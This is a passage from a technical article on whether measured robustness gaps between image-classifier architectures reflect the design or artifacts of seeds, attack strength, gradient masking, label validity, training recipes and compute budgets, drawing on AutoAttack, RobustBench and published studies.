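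The team concluded that the choice of architecture had a much greater effect than the seed. That holds for this population of designs, in which the middle half of the error rates was between 11.5% and 15.5%. The two designs trained 250 times had error rates of 11.9% and 14.5% in their original runs, a gap of 2.6 points in clean accuracy. The plain and modified WideResNets are much more alike, with a gap under attack of 0.38 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.29 points, a design that is truly worse by 2.6 points would almost never score higher in a comparison of single runs, while one that is worse by 0.38 points would do so about 18% of the time.

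## Can the choice of attack create the difference?

Averaging over many seeds doesn't correct for a weak attack, and a score under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Let r be a network's true robust accuracy and m the share of images that count as robust only because the attack missed something. For networks 1 and 2, the measured lead is

$$(r_1+m_1)-(r_2+m_2)=(r_1-r_2)+(m_1-m_2)$$

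If the attack misses the same number of images on both networks, the errors cancel in the comparison, however weak the attack is. If it misses 38 more images on the modified WideResNet-70-16 than on the plain one, those extra misses alone are enough to produce the modified network's lead.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the gradient to change the picture. When the gradient is flat, noisy or misleading, they can miss perturbations that fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking.

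An attack can make a network look more robust than it is, even when the architecture is ordinary. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores higher by s. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is then ln(1 + e^−s), and its slope is −1/(1 + e^s). At s = 5 the slope is only about −0.007, but PGD can still move because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes neither its answers nor its true robustness, but it shrinks the slope to about −10^−217, which a computer rounds to zero at the usual 32-bit precision. PGD then never leaves its starting point, so the image counts as robust.

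Architectures can cause the same problem. A layer that rounds its input to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Random layers make the gradient noisy. Some networks solve an optimization problem to produce an output, which makes the gradient very hard or slow to compute. Croce and colleagues exclude all three kinds of network from RobustBench.

A network can meet these conditions and still mask its gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) proposed an activation function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to how it will change. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by restarting AutoAttack's last attack 30 times instead of running it once. So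 at least 45 of the original 52.4 points came from perturbations that the first evaluation missed.

The training recipe can mask gradients too. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that Li and colleagues found masking with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss settings.

### What AutoAttack checks

AutoAttack's four attacks tend to fail for different reasons:

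| Attack | How it searches | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Like PGD, but adjusts its step size automatically | A badly chosen step size |
| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | The same search, with a loss that divides one gap between class scores by another | Large scores that flatten the cross-entropy gradient |
| FAB, targeted version | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Reliance on raising a loss within a fixed limit |
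| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's outputs | Gradients that are zero or misleading |

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both gaps in the ratio by 100, so the second loss doesn't change. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

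Square Attack runs last in AutoAttack and is normally weaker than a gradient-based attack, so it should find few failures that the earlier attacks missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack prints a warning that the final robust accuracy may still be too high. For Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. AutoAttack also prints warnings when a model breaks the RobustBench restrictions, for example by giving random answers.

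These warnings catch large errors but can miss small ones. The 0.2-point threshold is 20 images on CIFAR-10, more than half of the 38-image lead, so an unflagged score can still depend on some failures that a random search found by chance. No warning appears if all four attacks miss the same perturbations.

### When does a model need its own attack?

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular model. If part of the network has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If part of the network is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Croce and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks when AutoAttack prints a warning. They also point out that an adaptive attack can be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

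For standard adversarially trained networks, adding more attacks seems to matter little. The top three CIFAR-10 models on the 2021 leaderboard were all WideResNets, and a fifth attack lowered their scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. If the plain and modified WideResNet-70-16 behave similarly, perturbations that the attacks missed explain little of the 0.38-point difference between their scores.

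Scores deserve more suspicion when a model has new components. An attack outside AutoAttack lowered the score of the WideResNet with the MeanSparse operator by 2.18 points. Talluri also describes imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the loss dominates and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack that Guo and colleagues designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

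### How much does the gap change?

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. They tested each network with AutoAttack and with PGD-10, which takes ten steps:

| Architecture | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 points |
| SENet-18 | 54.01% | 48.72% | 5.29 points |
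| DenseNet-121 | 56.22% | 51.58% | 4.64 points |
| GoogleNet | 53.76% | 48.73% | 5.03 points |
| DPN26 | 53.88% | 48.50% | 5.38 points |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 points |

Every network scores higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, but the gap varies by almost a full point between networks. DPN26 leads ResNet-18 by 0.30 points under PGD-10 and trails it by one image under AutoAttack. WideResNet-34-10's lead over DenseNet-121 grows from 0.38 points under PGD-10 to 0.61 under AutoAttack. Both scores in each row come from the same trained weights, so the training seed can't explain these changes, though retrained networks might show a different pattern.

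The attack used in training also affects the excess. In one experiment on ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues weakened the training attack by stopping it soon after it had fooled the network. They let it run one step longer from each of two later epochs:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early, longer from epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
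| Stopped early, longer from epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Stopped early, longer from epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Training this way raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowers robust accuracy by less than 1 point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. If a paper's new architecture were trained this way and its baseline the usual way, reporting only PGD-10 could hide most of that loss.

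The differences can be larger on ImageNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 models attacked on 1,000 images. It includes two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152, one with extra layers meant to remove noise from the network's internal features. At 4/255, the version without these layers leads by 0.8 points under 100 steps of PGD (49.6% to 48.8%) and by 5.7 points under AutoAttack (46.7% to 41.0%).

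Two of the transformers almost tie under AutoAttack, with 49.6% for XCiT-L and 49.7% for ViT-B, but XCiT-L leads by 4.9 points under PGD. XCiT-L's PGD score of 57.1% is suspicious, because a single-step attack lowered its accuracy further, to 55.7%. PGD took a hundred steps and should have lowered accuracy at least as much, so either it got stuck or the table contains a mistake.

### Cheaper versions of AutoAttack

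Some researchers save computation by shortening AutoAttack. To test the replacement last layer, Wang omitted FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40. The resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard, but Wang also used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which could easily shift a score by that much on its own. Wang argues that the higher scores don't affect the comparisons because every network was tested with the same settings.

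That is true only if the shortened attack misses equally many images on both networks, and the new layer gives a specific reason to doubt this. The layer compares each image's features with an average for each class, computed partly from the other images in the batch using the labels that the old layer predicts for them. When one of those labels flips, the averages change abruptly and the attack can no longer rely on the gradient.

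Wang recognises this and uses an adaptive attack. It creates altered images using two substitutes for the real network, one with the old last layer and one with a smoothed version of the new layer, and tries them on the real network. Square Attack then attacks the real network directly. The original networks face gradient attacks on their own outputs, which are probably more effective than attacks through a substitute. Some of the gain may therefore arise because the attacks on the modified networks missed perturbations that would have fooled them. This concern applies even to the largest gain, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, which sampling error can't explain.

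### One perturbation size or a whole curve?

All the scores so far use a single perturbation limit. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every limit. To draw one, researchers search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. If its size is dᵢ for image i, with zero for images that the network gets wrong anyway, robust accuracy at limit ε is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]$$

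where the term in the sum is 1 if dᵢ exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. The curve is still an upper bound, because the search may not find the smallest perturbation.

The accuracy of the plain WideResNet-70-16 falls from 93.25% with no attack to 70.69% at a limit of 8/255, an average of 2.8 points for each 1/255. If the slope near 8/255 is close to that average, a lead of 0.38 points means that the modified network reaches the same accuracy at a limit about 0.13/255 larger, roughly a seventh of the smallest step in an ordinary colour value. With a gap this small, the order of the two networks could easily reverse at some other limit.

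Curves that are further apart can also cross. Liu and colleagues found that the ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers trails the other version by 5.7 points at 4/255 but leads at 8/255. Its developers trained it against perturbations of up to 16/255, while the other version was trained against perturbations of only up to 4/255. The team also uses perturbation size to explain a disagreement in earlier work. Tang and colleagues (2021) found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and Mahmood and colleagues (2021) found no advantage, but the two groups used different perturbation limits. Most of the adversarially trained architectures in ARES-Bench, however, kept a similar order across the range of perturbation sizes.

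Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built a replacement for AutoAttack that produces the whole curve. They started with a pool of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. They then used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries (passes through the network) among the attacks, based on results for 17 robust networks. They tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images for each.

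At the standard limits on the change to any single colour value, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 5 of the 13 networks, and its scores were 0.2 points higher on average. This close agreement between two quite different sets of attacks is good evidence that the choice of attack does not create gaps of several points. But the remaining disagreement is as large as a gap of 0.2 or 0.4 points.

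AutoAttack did worse on ℓ2 perturbations, where the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The new ensemble's scores were 1.5 points lower on average, but the drop varied between networks. Under AutoAttack, one CIFAR-10 network scores 70.9% and another scores 70.3%. The ensemble lowers the first network's score to 70.1% but finds no extra failures on the second. If each network is given its lower score, the first goes from six images ahead to two images behind.

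Scionis and colleagues also rank networks by the area under the curve, which equals the average size of the smallest perturbation found. This avoids choosing a limit, but it can hide that one network is more robust to small perturbations and the other to large ones. Their ensembles contain no gradient-free attack, so a network with masked gradients would look more robust than it is along its whole curve.

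A leaderboard lead of a few tenths at the standard limit also supports a claim about only one kind of perturbation, not about robustness in general. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first by this area for limits on single colour values fell into the bottom half under the three other measures of perturbation size. Talluri tested leading models on several kinds of perturbation and reports a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness.

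### What if the label no longer fits?

A stronger attack finds more perturbations that change the network's prediction, but some of them also change what the picture shows. In their human study, Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 images that no longer clearly fitted their label, about 7% of the full test set and 19 times the 38-image lead.

The team's other estimate, that people would get about 10% of all the attacked images wrong, is less direct. On average, the three human labellers chose the original class for about 64% of the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. The team assumed that they would have got the other 7,371 right, which gives an overall accuracy of 90.46%. But the same people mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors.

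In 39% of the 727 invalid images, the network and most of the human labellers chose the same "wrong" class. The benchmark counts this as a failure, so a network that kept the original label would score higher, even though the picture now seems to show something else.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The new score gives a better idea of how close the network is to human performance. However, ranking models on the remaining 9,273 images would be unfair, because this network got all the removed images wrong and another model might have got some of them right.

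AutoAttack also alters the pictures differently for each network, so we can't tell from these 727 images how many invalid ones affect the two WideResNet-70-16 scores. Even a small difference between the networks in the share of invalid images could remove most of the lead. Suppose the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, with the modified one right on 519 and the plain one right on 481. In the human study, about 28% of the failures were invalid. If the share were 30% for the plain network's 519 failures and 25% for the modified network's 481, dropping the invalid images would reduce the lead from 38 to two or three. To measure the actual shares, people would have to label about 1,000 altered images without knowing which network each came from. That is fewer than half as many as each person labelled in the original study.

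## How much of a lead comes from the training recipe?

More test images, more seeds and a stronger attack all make it clearer which of two trained networks is more robust, but not whether the architecture or the training recipe is responsible. Researchers ran into this problem when they compared the robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks.

### The case of the vision transformer

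Early in 2021, two teams reported that transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, called these comparisons unfair. The transformer typically had 86 million weights, while the CNN, ResNet-50, had 25 million, and the models also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs.

Bai and colleagues chose a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with 22 million weights. They first trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the ordinary way for 100 epochs, reaching clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%, respectively.

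Adversarial training worked for ResNet-50 but at first failed for DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. The researchers blamed data augmentation, the random changes that a recipe makes to the training images. The usual recipe for DeiT-S distorts the images (RandAugment), blends pairs of them (Mixup) and pastes pieces of one into another (CutMix). Adding adversarial perturbations made the images too hard to learn from. When the researchers kept the same architecture but started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%.

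The team then tried each network with the other's recipe. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points under 100 steps of PGD. ResNet-50's training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimizer, AdamW, and became unstable with strong augmentation. The only thing ResNet-50 borrowed from the transformer that helped was its activation function, the simple function that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, and DeiT-S uses GELU.

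| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's 9-point lead under AutoAttack became a tie. The remaining 0.01 points are five of the 50,000 test images.

Augmentation explained another large gap. In a patch attack, the attacker covers up to a tenth of the picture with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under this attack, and ResNet-50 had only 19.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's recipe raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. CutMix probably helps because it pastes patches from other images into the training images.

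The transformer kept an advantage on out-of-distribution images, which differ in kind from the training images. ImageNet-A contains unusually hard photographs, ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of objects.

| Test | ResNet-50, own recipe | ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe found | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 3.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
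| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 8.3% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe has only subtle effects here and that the key is the transformer's self-attention, which relates each patch to all the others. Their results suggest that the recipe matters more than that, since the best one they found for ResNet-50 removed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests.

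### Is an activation function part of the recipe?

Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe. The two functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. They have similar shapes, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU is smooth. Adversarial training relies on gradients to find perturbations, and earlier work had blamed this jump for weakening it.

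A practical way to classify such a choice is to ask whether someone needs to know it to run the finished network. The optimizer, weight decay and augmentation affect the weights and then drop out. The activation function stays, because the same weights give different answers with a different function. By that standard it belongs to the architecture, and Bai and colleagues' result means something different from what they suggest. A small change of architecture was worth 9 points to ResNet-50, at least with this recipe. (On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that GELU did slightly worse than ReLU.)

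Whether GELU counts as part of the architecture or the training recipe matters less for the dispute about transformers. Convolutional networks can use GELU as easily as transformers can, so a transformer's lead that disappears when both use it is no evidence that self-attention improves robustness.

The tie also depends on the attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists scores for the same two networks on RobustBench's 5,000 images. At 4/255, DeiT-S scores 36.56% and ResNet-50 35.54%. Under ℓ2 perturbations, which neither network was trained against, DeiT-S scores 41.40% and ResNet-50 18.16%. But self-attention isn't necessary for a high ℓ2 score either, since a purely convolutional ConvNeXt-T from another team gets 45.32%.

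### What did later comparisons find?

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs each, with the same learning-rate schedule and light augmentation, mostly without adversarial training. Transformers did better under attack, and convolutional networks did better on corruptions and other natural changes. Both findings disagree with those of Bai and colleagues.

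The shared recipe probably explains much of this, because it lacks the strong augmentation that transformers rely on. The transformer ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe and 75.1% with one designed for transformers. Its ImageNet-C score (here, higher is better) rose from 30.0 to 41.5, about level with the much smaller ResNet-50 under the shared recipe, but its score against a set of small adversarial attacks fell from 22.3 to 18.7. Both changes weaken the case for the reported ranking. The shared recipe also wasn't the same for every model, since the team used the AdamW optimizer for transformers and SGD for most convolutional networks.

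*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of Bai's team, contradicted the claim about self-attention. The team trained every network with the standard DeiT recipe and changed ResNet to cut the image into large patches, use larger convolution filters, and have fewer activation and normalization layers. The modified network had no attention but beat DeiT-S by 0.5 to 4.0 points on four out-of-distribution tests. Other researchers had developed the recipe for transformers, so it is unlikely to have favoured the convolutional networks. The margins may be overstated, because the team developed the changes on the same tests. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found no clear winner between transformers and ConvNeXt.

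Singh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the recipe can decide the ranking. They adversarially trained small versions of ConvNeXt and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and improved the recipe one step at a time. Both networks in this table begin with a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the image straight into patches:

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt's lead |
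|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% | 3.2 points |
| Initial weights from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% | −2.1 points |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | 3.5 points |
| 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% | 1.4 points |

The lead switches between ConvNeXt and the transformer twice. Each gap is at least 70 of the 5,000 test images, and the gap in the transformer's favour is 105, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversals. The two designs respond differently to the recipe. Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt's score by 5.3 points and lowered the transformer's by 0.3. A paper that reported only one of these rows could have presented its result as a fair comparison under identical settings.

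The recipe can also matter more than the choice between families. Singh and colleagues list four published versions of the plain ViT-S, with AutoAttack scores of 36.56%, 37.88%, 39.24% and 44.04%.

The more recent *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially trained 40 pretrained networks further on six small datasets, tuning the settings separately for each combination of network, loss and dataset. A convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The TRADES loss helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than standard adversarial training did, but made no clear difference for transformers. Pretraining remains a confounder because the networks were pretrained on different data. The overall winner, a ConvNeXt, was pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes.

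*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, says the early claims that transformers are more robust came from unfair comparisons, and describes transformers as more fragile during adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that most of these studies only compare scores and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training. Without that analysis, there is little basis for predicting which architecture will be more robust under an untried training recipe.

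### How much can one setting change the score?

Recipes differ just as often when the architecture stays the same. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs.

The papers also used three values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 shrinks the weights by 0.001% per update, and a value of 0.0005 shrinks them by 0.005%. Pang and colleagues tested all three values on two WideResNets, one twice as wide as the other:

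| Weight decay | 34-10, clean | 34-10, PGD-10 | 34-10, AutoAttack | 34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

Lowering weight decay from the highest value to the lowest reduced the narrower network's accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so tuning weight decay on clean images would not have revealed the drop. Doubling the width added only 0.3 to 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

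WideResNet-34-10 came first in Pang and colleagues' comparison of six architectures, all trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. It would have come last if it alone had used 0.0001.

Using default settings doesn't solve the problem. Pang and colleagues found that the defaults in the original TRADES code and in a widely used version of standard adversarial training differ in weight decay, in how PGD chooses its random starting point and in how the network normalizes its internal values during the attack. These differences alone can change robust accuracy by about 5 points. When the team raised the weight decay in TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005, its AutoAttack scores rose by 2 to 4 points, enough for this 2019 method to beat the leading models of late 2020.

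### Searched architectures against random ones

Research on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the architecture, has a useful control for the training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight random ones from the same set of options, all with that method's own training code, so any advantage of the code helps both groups.

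On CIFAR-10, the best method beat the random architectures it was compared with by 0.69 points of clean accuracy, and one method did worse than random. Changing only the training protocol for eight random architectures changed their average accuracy by more than 3 points between the simplest protocol and the most elaborate. With the most elaborate protocol, the best random architecture reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

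Not all of those 3 points come from the recipe as defined here, because the elaborate protocol also widened the networks, which is a change of architecture, and more than doubled the number of epochs. The architectures were also unusually alike. When the team trained 214 random ones with a single protocol, their scores ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Architecture had a much larger effect in the more varied population that Tuggener and colleagues sampled.

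*NASTransfer* (Panda, Merler and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with random architectures on ImageNet. Random choices were again hard to beat, but some search methods gave significant gains. The training tricks that help on small datasets gave no consistent improvement on large ones. The ratio of 3 to 0.69 is therefore specific to one dataset and one family of designs. The control is still worth copying in robustness papers, where a new design should beat other designs trained with the same code as well as older scores obtained with different code.

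### One shared recipe or two separate ones?

Let R(a, h) be the robust accuracy of architecture a with recipe h. If each architecture has its own recipe, the measured lead is

$$R(a_1,h_1)-R(a_2,h_2)=\big[R(a_1,h_2)-R(a_2,h_2)\big]+\big[R(a_1,h_1)-R(a_1,h_2)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the architectures under recipe 2. The second is what architecture 1 gains from switching to recipe 1.

There is no single correct way to divide a lead between recipe and architecture, because the value of a recipe depends on the architecture. In Bai and colleagues' tests with 100 steps of PGD, DeiT-S led the ReLU version of ResNet-50 by 8.1 points when trained with its own recipe, but trailed by 0.4 when trained with ResNet-50's. DeiT-S gained 8.4 points from its own recipe, so by this calculation the recipe accounts for the whole lead. The calculation could equally start from DeiT-S's recipe, but ResNet-50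 could hardly train with that one, so the architecture would then seem to be worth far more than 8 points.

Training both designs with the same recipe removes the difference in recipe, but the shared recipe is usually one that researchers developed for one of the two designs. A neutral setting is hard to find, as results with the optimizer AdamW show. DeiT-S needs AdamW, but in Pang and colleagues' test it lowered ResNet-18's AutoAttack score by 6 points, although they tried only one initial learning rate. Tang and colleagues found that AdamW harmed ResNet but raised the PGD score of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4 to 21.6.

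A comparison that uses a shared recipe can still be informative if we know which design the recipe probably favors. If researchers tuned the recipe for the older design and the new design still wins, the recipe probably doesn't explain the lead. If they tuned it for the new design, the same lead is much weaker evidence that the new design is better.

### Equal tuning budgets

Researchers usually tune the training recipe separately for each architecture. They fix a range of settings and a number of trials, say 20 per architecture, and choose each architecture's best trial using held-out validation images. They then retrain with the chosen settings and new seeds before testing. This compares the architectures using the best recipes found with equal tuning effort.

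Tuning effort can be equalized by compute or by number of trials. Neither rule is wrong, but they can produce different winners. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* set a total compute budget for tuning, which allowed fewer settings to be tried on networks that were slow to train. The paper defends this as realistic because users face the same constraint. With equal trials, the slower networks would have used more compute.

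The number of tuning trials can also change which design wins. Suppose one design scores 50% with any settings, while another scores 52% with one setting in ten and 46% with the rest. After k random trials, the chance of having found a good setting for the second design is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 27% after three trials and 88% after twenty. The first design therefore usually wins after three trials, but the second usually wins after twenty. Plotting each design's best score against the number of trials would show this reversal, which a single pair of scores would hide.

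A search can also find only settings within its range. Bai and colleagues fixed the training of DeiT-S by gradually strengthening the augmentation, which an ordinary search over learning rates and weight decay would not have tried. The best value of one setting also depends on the others. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size for WideResNet-34-10 from 128 to 512, its PGD-10 score fell by 6.4 points, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovered 5.3 of them. Anyone who varied one setting at a time would have concluded that large batches were bad for this network.

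Past tuning is harder to equalize. An established design such as WideResNet starts with settings that many teams have refined, while the developers of a new design may have tried dozens of versions before the first run they report. Yang and colleagues found no reported tuning time for any of the search methods they tested, and they recommend counting that time in the search budget unless the same settings work everywhere.

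Even if none of the settings matter, the design with more trials has more chances of a lucky seed, as Picard pointed out. Retraining both designs with new seeds removes most of this advantage, but adversarial training takes so much compute that many teams can train the largest networks only once.

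## Does the ranking hold at other training budgets?

Retraining with new seeds and fair tuning can establish which of two designs is more robust after a given amount of training, but the other design might be more robust after twice as much. The ranking may also depend on how researchers measure the amount of training, because two networks that match on one measure, such as epochs, usually differ on others, such as FLOPs or time.

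### What does an equal budget leave unequal?

An epoch is normally one pass through the training set, but researchers who add extra images often count every 50,000 images as an epoch. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) describe one such run as 400 epochs long. The run processes 20 million images, counting repeats, but only half come from CIFAR-10, so it uses each CIFAR-10 image about 200 times.

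Counting examples removes this ambiguity, but the same number of examples costs a large network far more than a small one. For adversarial training of WideResNets, Bartoldson and colleagues find that

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Training on one image takes as much arithmetic as 27 ordinary passes through the network, so each pass takes about 290 operations per weight. The figure is that high because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image. For the same number of images, WideResNet-70-16 needs about 45 times as much computation as WideResNet-28-4.

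Matching the number of parameters doesn't equalize computation either, because architectures differ in how often they use each weight. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, show this with one vision transformer that cuts the picture into patches of four different sizes:

| Patch size | Parameters | Billions of operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
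| 8 × 8 | 86.5 million | 78.54 | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 million | 17.63 | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 million | 4.42 | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 million | 0.93 | 0.11 ms |

The parameter counts differ by 10%, and the amounts of arithmetic by a factor of 84.

The same problem affects robustness research. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), the team behind the modified WideResNet, changed one component of ResNet-50 at a time in their ImageNet study *RobArch* and tried to keep the network near its original 26 million parameters. In one test they removed an early pooling layer that normally halves the height and width of the data passing through the network. The parameter count didn't change, and accuracy under PGD rose from 30.43% to 32.86%. But the later layers then had to process four times as many grid positions, which takes about four times as much arithmetic and may explain part of the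 gain.

FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, but they don't determine how long training takes. A processor can do many operations at once within a layer, but it has to run the layers one after another. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer transformer with a shallower, wider one of similar FLOPs and parameters. The deep network looked clearly better by those measures, but not when they measured time per image. Gowal and colleagues made a similar comparison under attack. WideResNet-46-15 and the shallower, wider WideResNet-28-20 both took about five hours to train, and the deeper one led by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 with extra images. Their smaller baseline network had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between seeds, so the first lead is probably real and the second is less certain.

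The best measure depends on which resource is limited. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, points out that training time is proportional to the cost of rented hardware, so it is a natural choice for anyone paying for rental. FLOPs are more informative for someone who wants to know whether a design will still be better on newer hardware.

### When the curves cross

Even if everyone agrees on the measure, the ranking can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose that two designs have these error rates under attack after C units of training (the numbers are invented):

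$$e_1(C)=0.30+0.40\,C^{-0.3},\qquad e_2(C)=0.26+0.50\,C^{-0.3}$$

The second design learns more slowly at first, but with unlimited training its error would approach 26%, compared with 30% for the first. The curves meet where 0.10 C^(−0.3) = 0.04, which gives C = 0.4^(−1/0.3), or about 21.

| Budget (C) | First design's error | Second design's error | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 76.00% | First, by 6.00 points |
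| 10 | 50.05% | 51.06% | First, by 1.01 points |
| 21 | 46.05% | 46.06% | Almost tied |
| 100 | 40.05% | 38.56% | Second, by 1.49 points |

A fair comparison would favor the first design if both were trained to C = 10, and the second if both were trained to C = 100.

A lead of a few tenths of a point at a single budget is especially ambiguous, because it could come from two curves that stay close together at every budget or from two that are about to cross. In this example, the gap is below 0.38 points for every budget between about 16 and 29, even though the designs eventually differ by 4 points.

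Accuracy curves do cross in practice. When Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small vision transformer, extra width improved clean accuracy more at small FLOP or parameter budgets, and extra depth improved it more at large ones. The evidence for robust accuracy is less direct. Singh and colleagues found that ConvNeXt lost more than half of its lead over the transformer when training increased from 50 to 300 epochs, but didn't train long enough to show whether the rest would disappear. Gowal and colleagues found that WideResNet-28-10 did slightly worse with the activation function GELU than with ReLU when trained on CIFAR-10 alone (50.66% vs. 50.80%), but clearly better with extra images and twice as many epochs (59.37% vs. 58.41%). This may not be a true reversal, because the first gap is well within seed variance. If it is, the extra images could be responsible rather than the longer training.

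For a fair comparison, each point on the curve needs its own training run with its own learning rate schedule. Testing a single long run every few epochs tends to underestimate what the network can reach on a shorter budget, because most recipes lower the learning rate on a schedule tied to the planned end of training, and much of the improvement comes after it drops. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce an example in which a large ResNet on a short schedule is ahead early on but finishes well below the same network on a long schedule.

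### Robust overfitting

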